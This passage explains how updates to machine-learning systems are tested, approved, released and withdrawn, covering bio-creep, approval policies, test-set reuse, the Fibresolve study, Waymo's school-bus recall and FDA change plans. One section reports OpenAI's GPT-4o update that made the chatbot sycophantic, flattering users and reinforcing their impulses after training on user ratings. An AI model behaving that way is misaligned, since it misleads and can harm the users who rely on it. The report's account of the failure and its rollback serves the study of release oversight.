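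BRIDGE is a stricter rule. It selects an update on two thirds of the data, tests it on the remaining third, and rotates the thirds. The update passes only if the lower confidence bound on its gain exceeds a set minimum. This cut the share of false improvements to 1.7% or less, although a rule like this will also reject some small but real improvements. The experiments mainly updated models built from decision trees, so the rates may differ for image networks.

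### Small losses add up

An update can be slightly harmful and still pass a non-inferiority test, because the margin permits a loss. Suppose a detector starts with a sensitivity of 90%, and each of five updates lowers it by two points:

| Version | Sensitivity | Change from the previous version | Change from version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | | |
| 2 | 88% | −2 points | −2 points |
| 3 | 86% | −2 points | −4 points |
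| 4 | 84% | −2 points | −6 points |
| 5 | 82% | −2 points | −8 points |
| 6 | 80% | −2 points | −10 points |

The detector can go from missing 10% of people to missing 20% by version 6, even if every update passes a test that allows it to be up to ten points worse than its predecessor. Drug researchers call this kind of decline bio-creep. It can occur when each new drug only has to be non-inferior to the last one approved.

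One remedy is to compare every new version with version 1. If the confidence interval extends three points either side of the estimate, version 4 would typically pass, because the lower end of its interval is −9, and version 5 would fail at −11. But a fixed reference becomes too lenient once the model improves. If sensitivity rose to 96% and then fell to 84%, the latest version could still pass against version 1 despite the 12-point drop.

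An absolute floor works without a reference version. A floor of 85% would exclude versions 4, 5 and 6. Developers can derive the floor from the hazard analysis, as the tow vehicle's team did when it limited misses of kneeling workers to 0.4%. A good model could still decline towards the floor, so developers could also compare each update with the best earlier version.

### Policies for a stream of updates

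Feng and colleagues simulated several policies for approving updates to medical software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had proposed letting manufacturers follow an agreed protocol for updates, but had not specified how the protocol should test them. The policies were:

- **Blind** approves every update.
- **Fixed** keeps the first version forever.
- **Reset** compares each update with the most recently approved version.
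- **Baseline** compares each update with the first version.
- **BAC**, for "bad approval count", compares each update with every version approved so far.
- **BABR**, for "bad approval and benchmark ratios", makes the same comparisons but allows more risk to a developer who demonstrates clear improvements.

An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with at least one earlier approved version. BAC limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of time. Each proposed update uses part of an error budget, and that part becomes available again when the update's test leaves the window. BAC compares the update with earlier approved versions, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first failure. An unacceptable update can be approved only if it wrongly passes the first comparison it should fail, so BAC needs no extra correction for the number of comparisons.

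BABR divides the number of bad approvals by one plus the number of new benchmarks. A benchmark is an approved version that has been shown to be superior to the previous benchmark. Counting ordinary approvals instead would let a manufacturer inflate the denominator by repeatedly switching between two nearly identical models.

The simulated models sorted patients into two groups, and the non-inferiority margin was five points for both sensitivity and specificity. In one scenario, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, with the measure that declined alternating from one update to the next. Each update was acceptable compared with its predecessor, but after every two updates both measures were 1.25 points lower. In another, the updates improved for a while and then alternated between periods of decline and improvement. In a third, the developer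 retrained the model on a growing data set, so most updates helped.

| Policy | Final sensitivity, steady decline | Final sensitivity, alternating updates | Average sensitivity over time, growing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Fell to chance level | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Fixed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
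| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

When updates got steadily worse, Reset allowed bio-creep and Baseline prevented most of it. When updates alternated, Baseline did badly because almost any version could beat the weak first one, and it approved about 43 versions in 100 steps. BAC and BABR worked well under both patterns, which matters because a regulator can't know in advance which pattern a manufacturer's updates will follow.

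They were slower to approve good updates. With growing data, average sensitivity was almost ten percentage points lower under BAC than under Blind, although the final versions were nearly equal at 95.2% and 95.8%. Most of the delay came from testing at all, since Reset, which also tests updates, was only 1.5 points ahead of BAC. When every proposed update was a large improvement, average sensitivity was 79.0% under Blind, 77.1% under Reset and 75.3% under BAC. The delay harms patients because the older model misses cases that the waiting update would have found.

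BAC also permits some errors. The simulations allowed an expected 0.2 bad approvals per 15-step window, so about two could occur over 150 steps. An infinitely long window would give stronger protection, but the policy would keep using up its error allowance and never regain any. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could thoroughly review the model every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling updates in between.

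These guarantees assume that the patient population stays much the same. In a simulation where the better of two models kept changing, BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the original model. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) explores policies for shifting data.

### Reusing one test set

BAC and BABR test updates on newly collected data. Labelled data are expensive, so developers may want to run every version on the same test set. The set then gradually loses its independence, even if nobody trains on it. Suppose the detector's developers try brighter training images and the new version passes, then try still brighter ones and that version passes too. They may be adapting the detector to the lighting in the test images rather than to the factory. Sun and colleagues describe an extreme case in which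 a model would pass every time because it copies a sound method's answers on every stored test case, but would fail on everything else.

*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) simulates a developer who exploits this. The starting model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer submitted 50 changes to a test set of 100 cases and learned only whether each one passed. After a pass, the developer pushed further in the same direction. With a 10% error level for each test, the tests approved at least one inferior version in 75% of runs. Judging by the tests, the AUC (the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one) had risen by at least 0.02, but it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average. Fifty tests on fresh data would also have produced some false approvals, so leakage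 doesn't account for all of the 75%.

Telling the developer only "approved" or "not approved" limits the leak and makes it possible to calculate a correction. The developer's choice of the next update can depend on all the earlier answers. There is one possible first update, two possible second ones and four possible third ones, so T tests involve up to

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(T−1) = 2^T − 1

possible updates. For 15 tests this is 32,767. A Bonferroni correction that covers all of them with a total risk of 10% would require each test to pass at a level of about 0.000003. If the developer had fixed all 15 updates in advance, the level would be 0.0067.

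Feng and colleagues made the correction less severe by transferring an update's error allowance to later tests when the update passes. This doesn't increase the chance of at least one false approval, because if the approved update was good, no error occurred, and if it was harmful, the run already contains a false approval. Two further methods also account for similarities between successive versions' predictions. One requires the developer to specify a hypothetical series of updates in advance, and has more statistical power when the real updates resemble it.

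In a simulation with 15 tests on 800 cases, most of the proposed updates were beneficial. On average, plain Bonferroni approved two updates, recycling alone approved 4.5, and the method with hypothetical updates approved 5.5. The final AUC was 0.75 under Bonferroni and 0.80 under the method with hypothetical updates. The methods ranked in the same order on intensive care records, where the models predicted dangerously low blood pressure, but the differences were smaller.

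Other researchers add random noise to the reported scores or round them coarsely, but Feng and colleagues note that these approaches need very large test sets. Any limit on feedback makes faults harder to fix. The tow vehicle's developers could improve their rejected candidate only because they saw which workers it missed, and they then needed fresh verification data. A developer could keep one set of images to diagnose faults and a sealed set for approval, but the sealed set would still need corrected thresholds or eventually have to be replaced.

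### The Fibresolve update

Fibresolve is software that examines computed tomography (CT) scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a lung disease that doctors struggle to distinguish from more than 200 related conditions. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, July 2026) compared Fibresolve's first two versions. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second network that also takes in the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, a measure of how much air the patient can breathe out. If any of these are missing, the software uses version 1.

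The manufacturer, IMVARIA, made the change under a predetermined change control plan, which lets it make listed changes without a new submission to the FDA. Both versions were run on the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had IPF and 217 had other lung diseases. Surgical tissue supported the diagnosis in 94.7% of cases. The 137 patients with thin-slice scans, the kind Fibresolve is intended for, were also analyzed separately.

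| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all patients | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) | 3 more found |
| Specificity, all patients | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) | 3 fewer false alarms |
| Sensitivity, thin slices | 55.0% (22 of 40) | 57.5% (23 of 40) | 1 more found |
| Specificity, thin slices | 82.5% (80 of 97) | 84.5% (82 of 97) | 2 fewer false alarms |

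Sensitivity across all patients rose by 3.6 points (paired 95% interval −1.2 to +9.1), and specificity rose by 1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7). Both intervals lie well above the margin of −10, so version 2 passed its non-inferiority test, and it would have passed with a margin of two points. Both intervals also include zero, so the study did not show that version 2 is better. Version 2 would therefore fail the combined rule from the 2019 study of approval policies, which requires superiority on at least one measure.

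The two versions agreed on 96.7% of patients and disagreed on ten. Version 2 had six more correct results overall, so it must have corrected eight errors and made two new ones. The thin-slice group had seven disagreements and a net gain of three, which means five corrections and two new errors. Both new errors were therefore in the group for which the software is intended.

The study used McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, to compare how often each version indicated IPF. Both versions did so for 63 patients, and the reported p-value was 1.00. Applying the same test to the eight corrections and two new errors gives a p-value of about 0.11, so the improvement could be due to chance.

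The ten-point margin was loose because it would have allowed sensitivity to fall from 41% to about 31%, a loss of roughly a quarter of the IPF patients whom version 1 finds. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues based the margin on the lower end of version 1's confidence interval. A smaller original study would have produced a wider interval and therefore a looser margin, even though a missed diagnosis would be just as harmful.

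The study also set absolute floors of 30% for sensitivity and 80% for specificity. For all patients, version 2's intervals are 34.4% to 55.3% for sensitivity and 83.0% to 91.7% for specificity, both entirely above the floors. In the thin-slice group, the specificity interval is 76.0% to 90.4%, so the true value there could be below the floor.

The floors will matter more for later versions. FDA (2025) cleared a plan that compares each new version with "the prior version" and also applies the absolute statistical standards used for the original device. Version 2 is compared with the original. From version 3 onwards, comparisons with the prior version alone could allow bio-creep, and the absolute standards would have to limit it.

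FDA had already used these 300 patients to assess version 1. According to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, the test data are from 2005 to 2018, and the results may not apply to modern scanners. The agency also disagreed with the original study's choice of endpoints and required another study after release, using modern scans. Running version 2 on the old scans compares the two versions precisely, but it can't show how well either works on modern scanners.

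The developers trained version 2 on different patients and kept the 300 test cases locked, which reduces the risk of leakage. But version 1's results on the test patients were already known, and the risk will grow if later versions are tested on the same cases. The full design of version 2 is proprietary, and several of the study's authors work for IMVARIA, including its chief executive, Joshua Reicher. An independent test on recent scans would give stronger evidence of how version 2 performs in current practice.

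## How are new versions released, watched and withdrawn?

An acceptance test measures a new version on data already collected, so it can't show how people will react to what the vehicle does or which rare faults will appear over thousands of hours of use. Developers find this out in stages, letting the new version affect more of the real world at each stage.

### From simulation to the whole fleet

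Zeller and colleagues' test sequence for driverless trains starts with simulation, moves to hardware tests and ends with shadow mode, where the new model receives live inputs without controlling the train. A company with many vehicles can also stage the release, giving the new version to a few vehicles first and to the rest if nothing goes wrong.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
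|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Failures in dangerous scenes that nobody could stage safely | Objects and behaviour that the simulator's designers left out |
| Hardware tests | Slow responses, loss of numerical precision, badly timed sensor readings | Reactions of real people |
| Shadow mode | Differences from the current version on real inputs | Consequences of the new version's own actions |
| Limited release | Effects of those actions at a few sites | Rare faults, and conditions at other sites |
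| Wider release | Rarer faults and more varied conditions | Failures that nobody notices or reports |

Suppose the tow vehicles' manufacturer installs a new version on ten of its 200 vehicles for two weeks. At 16 hours a day, those ten vehicles collect 10 × 16 × 14 = 2,240 hours. A fault that occurs once every 200 hours would appear about 11 times, and the other 190 vehicles would never have it. A fault that occurs once every 10,000 hours would have about a 20% chance of appearing (1 − e^(−0.224)). After a full release, it would occur about once every three days across the fleet.

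A limited release therefore protects well against common faults but offers little protection against rare ones. Its sites and dates also matter, because two weeks in June at a factory without windows would not expose faults caused by low winter sun.

### The limits of shadow mode

Shadow mode works well for questions about single images. As with replayed recordings, people need to examine only the images on which the versions' outputs differ. This misses errors that both versions make, such as failing to draw a box around the same person.

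Shadow testing is less useful for finding out what would have happened if the new version had been driving, because the old version still controls the vehicle. Suppose a tow vehicle approaches a worker waiting beside an aisle at 1.5 metres per second. The new version detects the worker from 9 metres away and would brake at once. The old version detects the worker two seconds later, from 6 metres away. By then the vehicle has travelled 3 metres at full speed, and every later image shows the aisle from a position that the new version would have reached later or not at all.

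The worker is also responding to the old version's driving. If the vehicle had slowed earlier, the worker might have stepped out in front of it, or another vehicle might have come too close behind. The recording can't contain either event. In symbols, the next situation depends on the present one and on the vehicle's action:

x_(t+1) = W(x_t, a_t)

Here x_t is the situation at time t, a_t is the action, and W is how the world, including the people in it, responds. Shadow mode records W only for the old version's actions, so once the new version would have acted differently, what would have happened next is unknown.

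Engineers can switch to a simulator at that moment, but the simulator needs a model of how the worker behaves. They can try several, such as a worker who waits, one who steps out and one who hurries across. Avoiding a collision in all three cases is stronger evidence that a new version is safe than avoiding one under a single guess. Neither method can show how workers' habits will change after months around a vehicle that brakes earlier.

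### Waymo's twelve criteria

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, uses to judge whether a candidate is ready for release. According to *Safe to Deploy*, Waymo's summary of the paper, the company carries out this review before safety-relevant software updates, expansion into new areas and the introduction of new vehicle platforms. Someone must therefore first decide whether an update is safety-relevant.

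The criteria fall roughly into three groups:

| Question | Criteria | What reviewers examine |
|---|---|---|
| Is the engineering work complete? | System safety; cybersecurity; verification and validation | Hazard analyses, weaknesses that attackers could use, and requirements that have not passed their tests |
| How is the system likely to drive? | Collision avoidance; predicted collision risk; impeded progress; compliance with road rules; interactions with vulnerable road users; high-severity risks | Scenario tests, predicted collision rates, needless stops, traffic violations, and behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists |
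| Are known and new problems under control? | Conservative severity estimates; risk management; field safety | Software bugs judged by their worst plausible outcome, unresolved risks with deadlines, and reports from vehicles in service |

Most of the driving criteria compare the candidate with a set target or with human drivers. For example, Waymo's collision avoidance tests compare it with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict develop. The predicted collision rate combines real collisions and near misses with simulations of how events could have turned out differently, so it relies partly on assumptions about how other people would have reacted.

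Reviewers also use earlier releases to assess a new one. They check whether the candidate's predicted collision risk is worse than its predecessors' and link changes in that risk to particular engineering work. A separate "hillclimbing report" compares frequently measured indicators between releases to confirm that an update had the intended effect. The report informs the decision but is not one of the twelve criteria. Reviewers also use driving data from earlier approved versions if they consider it still relevant, so they must judge whether miles from different versions can be pooled.

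The guidelines do not require a candidate to be non-inferior to the last release on every criterion. A candidate could therefore be worse in one area and still be approved if it met its targets there.

### Who decides, and what they decide

At Waymo, each assessment method has an owner, who recommends targets and writes a report on the candidate. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board approves the targets and makes the final decision. Waymo sets or reconfirms the targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to choose targets that the candidate is already known to meet.

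The Board also decides how to release an approved version. It can exclude new conditions, such as denser fog, from the operational design domain. It can set the pace of the rollout, limit the fleet's total mileage and divide that mileage between cities. If a version causes harm at a rate of λ per mile, the expected harm over m miles is λm, so halving the mileage halves the expected harm even when nobody knows λ.

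None of the twelve criteria automatically outranks the others. Favarò and colleagues argue that nobody can yet combine risks from such different sources into one number, so the final judgement is partly qualitative. They add that a single event can block a release, and has done so. But in an overall judgement, good results in some areas may outweigh a worrying result in another, and outsiders can't tell whether this has happened.

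Waymo's process fits batch updates in that approval happens at discrete points and covers a particular combination of hardware and software for a particular use.

The paper omits numerical targets, so readers can see what Waymo examines but not how well a candidate has to perform. Favarò and colleagues want industry and regulators to discuss which measures to use before agreeing on minimum benchmarks. The paper is also Waymo's own account. A separate team writes the safety case and another reviewer checks it for bias, but they all work within the company's process.

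### Replacing one version with another

Engineers can install an approved version either during offline maintenance or while the system is operating, a distinction made by Ashmore and colleagues. Swapping in a finished, tested model during operation is still a batch update.

The simplest way to install a new version is to put the system into a safe state first. A tow vehicle can park, copy the new version into spare storage, restart and run a self-test. If the self-test fails, the vehicle restarts with the old version.

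Some systems can't easily stop for an update. If such a system has two channels, engineers can update one while the other stays in control. The updated channel can run in shadow mode for a while before it takes over, and the engineers then update the other one. During installation the system has no working backup. While the channels run different versions, a safety mechanism that compares them may also flag ordinary differences as faults.

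A program can also replace part of its code while it is running, for example between two camera frames. This is difficult with a neural network that stores information about recent frames, because the new network may be unable to use what the old one stored. If the new network starts with an empty memory, it may briefly lose track of a person who has just walked behind a rack. There is little reason to accept this risk with a tow vehicle that can be parked for the update.

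### Checking the update package

The vehicle must also check that it has received the right file. It can detect accidental corruption by calculating a hash, a short value derived from the file's contents, and comparing it with the published hash. Almost any change to the file produces a different hash. This check doesn't stop an attacker who can replace both the file and the published hash.

A digital signature protects against this attack. The manufacturer signs the hash with a secret key, and the vehicle checks the signature with the matching public key. An attacker without the secret key can't produce a valid signature for an altered file. But if the attacker has stolen the key or poisoned the training data before the manufacturer signed the model, the vehicle will accept the harmful version as genuine.

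An attacker could reinstall an old version with a known weakness, because its signature is still valid. Vehicles can prevent this by refusing any version number lower than the current one, but this also blocks a legitimate return to an older model. The manufacturer can still restore an older model by signing it again under a new, higher number.

A genuine file can still be wrong for a particular vehicle. A detector trained on images from a new camera might run without any error message on a vehicle with the old camera, but miss people. The package should therefore list the hardware, camera settings and other software that the developers tested the model with, and the vehicle should install the package only if its own setup matches.

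During a staged release, vehicles of the same type run different versions, so investigators need to know which version was in control during an incident. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked Waymo for this information. It also asked when Waymo had withdrawn unmodified versions and whether modified components were interchangeable with earlier ones.

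### Going back to an earlier version

Rollback means withdrawing a new version and reinstalling an earlier one. It works best when developers have kept the earlier version ready to install, tested it with the current hardware and software, and agreed beforehand which observations will trigger a rollback.

Returning to an earlier version brings back that version's faults. If the factory found a serious fault in version 5 of the tow vehicles' detector and returned to version 4, which missed too many kneeling workers, it would also have to restore the walking-pace limit.

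Developers can instead release a corrected version, often called a hotfix. This keeps the update's benefits, but the faulty version stays in service while engineers find the cause and test the repair, unless they restrict or stop operation.

### The school-bus recall

US drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. In 2025, an update caused some Waymo cars to stop for these buses and then drive on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's own chronology, which the company had to submit to the regulator.

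Waymo's software already had features to keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The release of 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction, and the car moved off.

The features for avoiding obstruction were in place before August and had not caused this behaviour. The fault appeared when Waymo changed the predictions that fed into them. If engineers had assumed that the existing evidence about those features was still valid because nobody had rewritten them, they would have missed the problem in their safety case.

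| Date in 2025 | Event | Days after first known event |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Date of the release with the new prediction method | −33 |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release broadly | About −7 |
| 22 September | A car slows for a school bus, then proceeds too early | 0 |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides on a hotfix | 38 |
| 5 November | Waymo starts installing the hotfix | 44 |
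| 17 November | All affected cars have the hotfix | 56 |
| 2 December | The Safety Board decides to conduct a recall | 71 |
| 10 December | Waymo submits the recall report | 79 |

Waymo had updated all 3,067 recalled vehicles before its Board decided on the recall. The decision on the hotfix came 38 days after the first known event, and validating and installing it took only 18 more. Faster detection and diagnosis would therefore have saved more time than faster installation. The chronology doesn't include a return to the pre-August release.

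Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, dated between 25 September and 14 November. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) puts the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week, which gives roughly 14 million miles over those seven weeks, or one citation per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a limited release covering 5% of the fleet's mileage would have produced one citation every 12 weeks on average.

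Citations miss some events, so a search of driving records could have found the fault sooner. Waymo's own monitoring found the first known event, which did not lead to a citation. Shadow mode could also have helped in principle. The old release would have kept the car waiting when the new one would have moved it, and engineers could have looked for such differences near school buses.

NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October because of a media report about another kind of encounter. In Atlanta on 22 September, a Waymo car had approached a stopped bus from a side street, paused and driven around it near children getting off. Waymo said the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*. The company also said then that it had already made improvements and planned more.

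### After the fix

On 20 November, the Austin school district in Texas complained to Waymo about 19 violations since the start of the school year. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) reports five violations after 5 November, when Waymo sent a letter offering reassurance about its software updates. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

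Waymo had only begun to install the hotfix on 5 November, so some of the cars in those five incidents may still have been running the faulty version. It is unclear from the count alone whether the hotfix failed or had not yet been installed.

The district asked Waymo to stop driving in the area during school travel hours until it could guarantee compliance. This restriction would have reduced the risk whatever its cause, but made the taxi service less useful. Waymo refused, a district spokesperson said in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The district had counted 20 violations by 1 December. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, put the total at 23 by late January. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025, so some may predate the August release and have another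 cause.

The same hazard arose in another way in Austin on 12 January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. It then sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

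Five other vehicles passed the same bus. A hotfix that stops the software from treating a waiting car as an obstruction can't correct a remote assistant's wrong answer. The safety case for such a release has to cover the remote assistants, their training and what they can see on their screens, as well as the model. The Board has not yet determined the probable cause, and it later added a 25 March incident to its investigation, as Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports.

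In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the recall remedy had been adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when every affected car had the hotfix. This is strong evidence that the remedy did not remove the hazard. It doesn't show that the original fault survived, because later incidents may have had other causes. It also doesn't show that the rate rose, because the number of incidents identified depends on how many stopped buses the cars encountered and how carefully people looked for violations.

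Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Austin's count had risen by three between 1 December and late January, or about one every three weeks. As a rough estimate, 20 school weeks at that rate would bring about seven more, and the chance of none would be e^(−7), or about 0.1%. If enforcement stayed the same, the cars' behaviour has probably improved since the winter. The improvement could come from later software, better remote assistance or less driving near school buses, but it would be evidence about the model only if it came from later software.

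### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

Release tests can also miss a fault that makes a product more popular. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a language model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and reinforcing their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI gives its own account of what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

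The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's tests on stored prompts generally gave good results, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. But such trials relied partly on the same kind of ratings that OpenAI had added to the training reward, so a model that had learned to please its users could score well in both training and trials. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk.

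Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company weighed their impressions against the favourable measurements and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI had recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, then on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The company could replace the model on its own servers without updating any vehicles or devices. It has since promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when user trials look good, and to add sycophancy tests to its release process.

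## Which updates can be made without a new approval?

OpenAI didn't need a regulator's permission to release or withdraw its GPT-4o update. The maker of a medical device often needs permission to update it, because the regulator authorised a particular version. In the United States, the FDA can now authorise some updates before the manufacturer has made them. European law contains a similar arrangement, but its main duties for medical devices don't apply until August 2028.

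### From locked algorithms to change plans

A locked algorithm stays the same during use, while an adaptive algorithm keeps learning. In 2019, the FDA published a discussion paper on regulating software that changes in this way. Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Predetermined Change Control Plans* that device rules assume the product in use is the one the regulator approved, but an adaptive algorithm changes from the version that was tested without the manufacturer's supervision. Locking it solves this problem, but a locked version can become less accurate while its replacement waits for approval.

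A manufacturer can replace one locked version with another, but FDA's review takes months. Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found a median review time of 151 days for the AI devices cleared this way in 2024. For the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device, the median was 372 days. A developer who updated a model every ten weeks would have two more versions ready before a typical 510(k) review of the first ended.

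The 2019 paper proposed a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which a manufacturer submits with the device and which lists future changes and the tests they must pass. Congress later wrote such plans into section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which covers every type of medical device, with or without AI. FDA published draft guidance for AI devices in April 2023, finalized it in December 2024 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, and issued the current edition in August 2025. Unlike the statute, the guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer may use another approach that satisfies the law.

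These plans have not brought many adaptive devices into use. *AEGIS*, an October 2026 paper on governing medical AI after release, reports that AI devices on the market are generally still locked. For now, the plans mainly let manufacturers replace one locked version with the next more quickly.

### What a plan contains

The description of modifications lists what the manufacturer intends to change. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the policy, recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. For each change, the description states whether software or a person will install it, and whether every device will get the same version or versions will vary by site. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) adds that the description should state how often updates may occur.

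The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the updated model's performance against set pass marks, and deliver updates to users. A table links each planned change to the parts of the protocol that apply to it, so a reviewer can check that every change has a test.

The protocol must also cover failed tests. In *Small Change*, a commentary on the guidance, Baumhardt (2025) explains that the manufacturer must record an "unresolvable failure" and abandon the change. If the cause is unrelated to the plan, such as a faulty scanner in the test laboratory, the manufacturer may test again. Retesting is reasonable in that case, but it increases the risk of a false approval, just as repeated updates do. A harmful update with a 5% chance of passing each test has about a 14% chance of passing at least one of three tests on fresh data. A careful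 plan would therefore define which failures are resolvable and limit the number of retests.

The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias against some groups of patients. It compares the device with each change to the unmodified device, then covers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. A short list of changes helps here too, because three optional changes can produce 2³ − 1 = 7 different modified devices, while ten can produce 1,023.

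Using the unmodified device as the reference offers some protection against a series of small losses. FDA applies a similar rule to competitors. A company that claims its product is equivalent to a device with a plan must compare the product with the version FDA reviewed, not with a later version released under the plan without FDA review.

### Which changes fit

FDA describes three kinds of change that may be suitable for AI devices:

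- better measured performance, for example after retraining on new data from the same kind of patient and the same type of input
- new sources of input, such as another scanner that produces the same type of image
- some changes in use, such as adding support for a group of patients within the original population once enough data about them exist

A planned change must keep the device within its intended use. It should not normally change the indications for use, which are the conditions and patients for which FDA authorised the device. FDA may make an exception for a limited change to them, such as naming an additional compatible device.

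If the plan lists a change, and the change has followed the plan's methods and met its pass marks, the manufacturer can record its reasoning and release the update without another FDA review. Otherwise, the ordinary rules apply. Those rules have always allowed some minor changes without a new submission or a plan. But a plan is meant to contain only changes that would otherwise need a submission, so an update that fails the plan's conditions will usually need a new submission.

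Baumhardt notes that an unauthorised departure from the plan can make the device legally "adulterated and misbranded", which allows FDA to seek its seizure or a court order. Changing the plan generally needs authorisation too. If a manufacturer makes a significant change to the device that the plan doesn't cover, it has to establish the plan again as part of the new submission.

### One permitted and one excluded change

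FDA's webinar describes a hypothetical imaging system that comes packaged with a drug. The drug makes tissue easier to image, and the software highlights areas that may be cancerous. The authorised plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to find lesions faster, as long as sensitivity and specificity don't fall below set levels.

The manufacturer retrains the model according to the protocol. Image processing becomes 20% faster, and tests show that accuracy is statistically equivalent to the original model's. The plan lists this change and the model has passed the agreed tests, so the manufacturer can release it without a new submission.

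Next, the manufacturer wants a version for use with a different dose of the drug. The plan doesn't mention this change, and it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, so the manufacturer must make a new submission. A different dose might alter how lesions look in the images, and then the earlier tests would no longer represent the model's inputs. Changing the dose also raises questions about the drug, which the AI guidance doesn't cover.

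The wording of a pass mark can decide whether an update is permitted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plan requires a sensitivity of at least 90% and a retrained model finds 184 of 200 lesions, or 92%. The model passes if the requirement applies to the measured sensitivity, but fails if the whole 95% confidence interval must lie above 90%, because the interval starts at about 87%. With the same measured sensitivity, the manufacturer would need about 860 lesions to pass the stricter test. A reviewer who approves the plan is choosing between these standards for every later update.

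### Automatic updates

FDA doesn't rule out automatic updates, but it recognises that they are more complex and weighs the benefits and risks of each case. It suggests that manufacturers limit what an update may do, and particularly encourages them to discuss automatic or local updates with the agency before submitting a plan.

An automatic update can be a batch update rather than online learning. For example, a hospital's computer could collect scans for a month, retrain a copy of the model, test it and install it overnight without anyone's approval. The manufacturer could set the pass marks for the test in advance, but it would also need a trustworthy supply of labelled test cases at each hospital.

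True online learning may leave no chance to test the new parameters, so a plan would need another way to show that every permitted change was safe. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that an authorised plan is not general permission for autonomous learning or for replacing the model without restriction.

### How many devices have a plan?

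Almarie and colleagues examined FDA's public summaries for 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 and found plans for 28 of them (16.7%). More than half of these were radiology devices. In its *2025 Year in Review*, Innolitics, a consultancy that works with device makers, counted 30 plans among 295 clearances that year.

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, covered 2023 through 2025 and found far fewer. They identified 43 plans among 794 devices, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Carvalho and colleagues also report a low figure, 15 AI devices with plans by the end of 2024.

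| Count | Period | AI devices | Devices with a plan | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carvalho and colleagues | Up to the end of 2024 | 1,016 | 15 | 1.5% |
| Almarie and colleagues | 2024 | 168 | 28 | 16.7% |
| Innolitics | 2025 | 295 | 30 | 10% |
| Dabek and colleagues | 2023–2025 | 794 | 43 | 5.4% |

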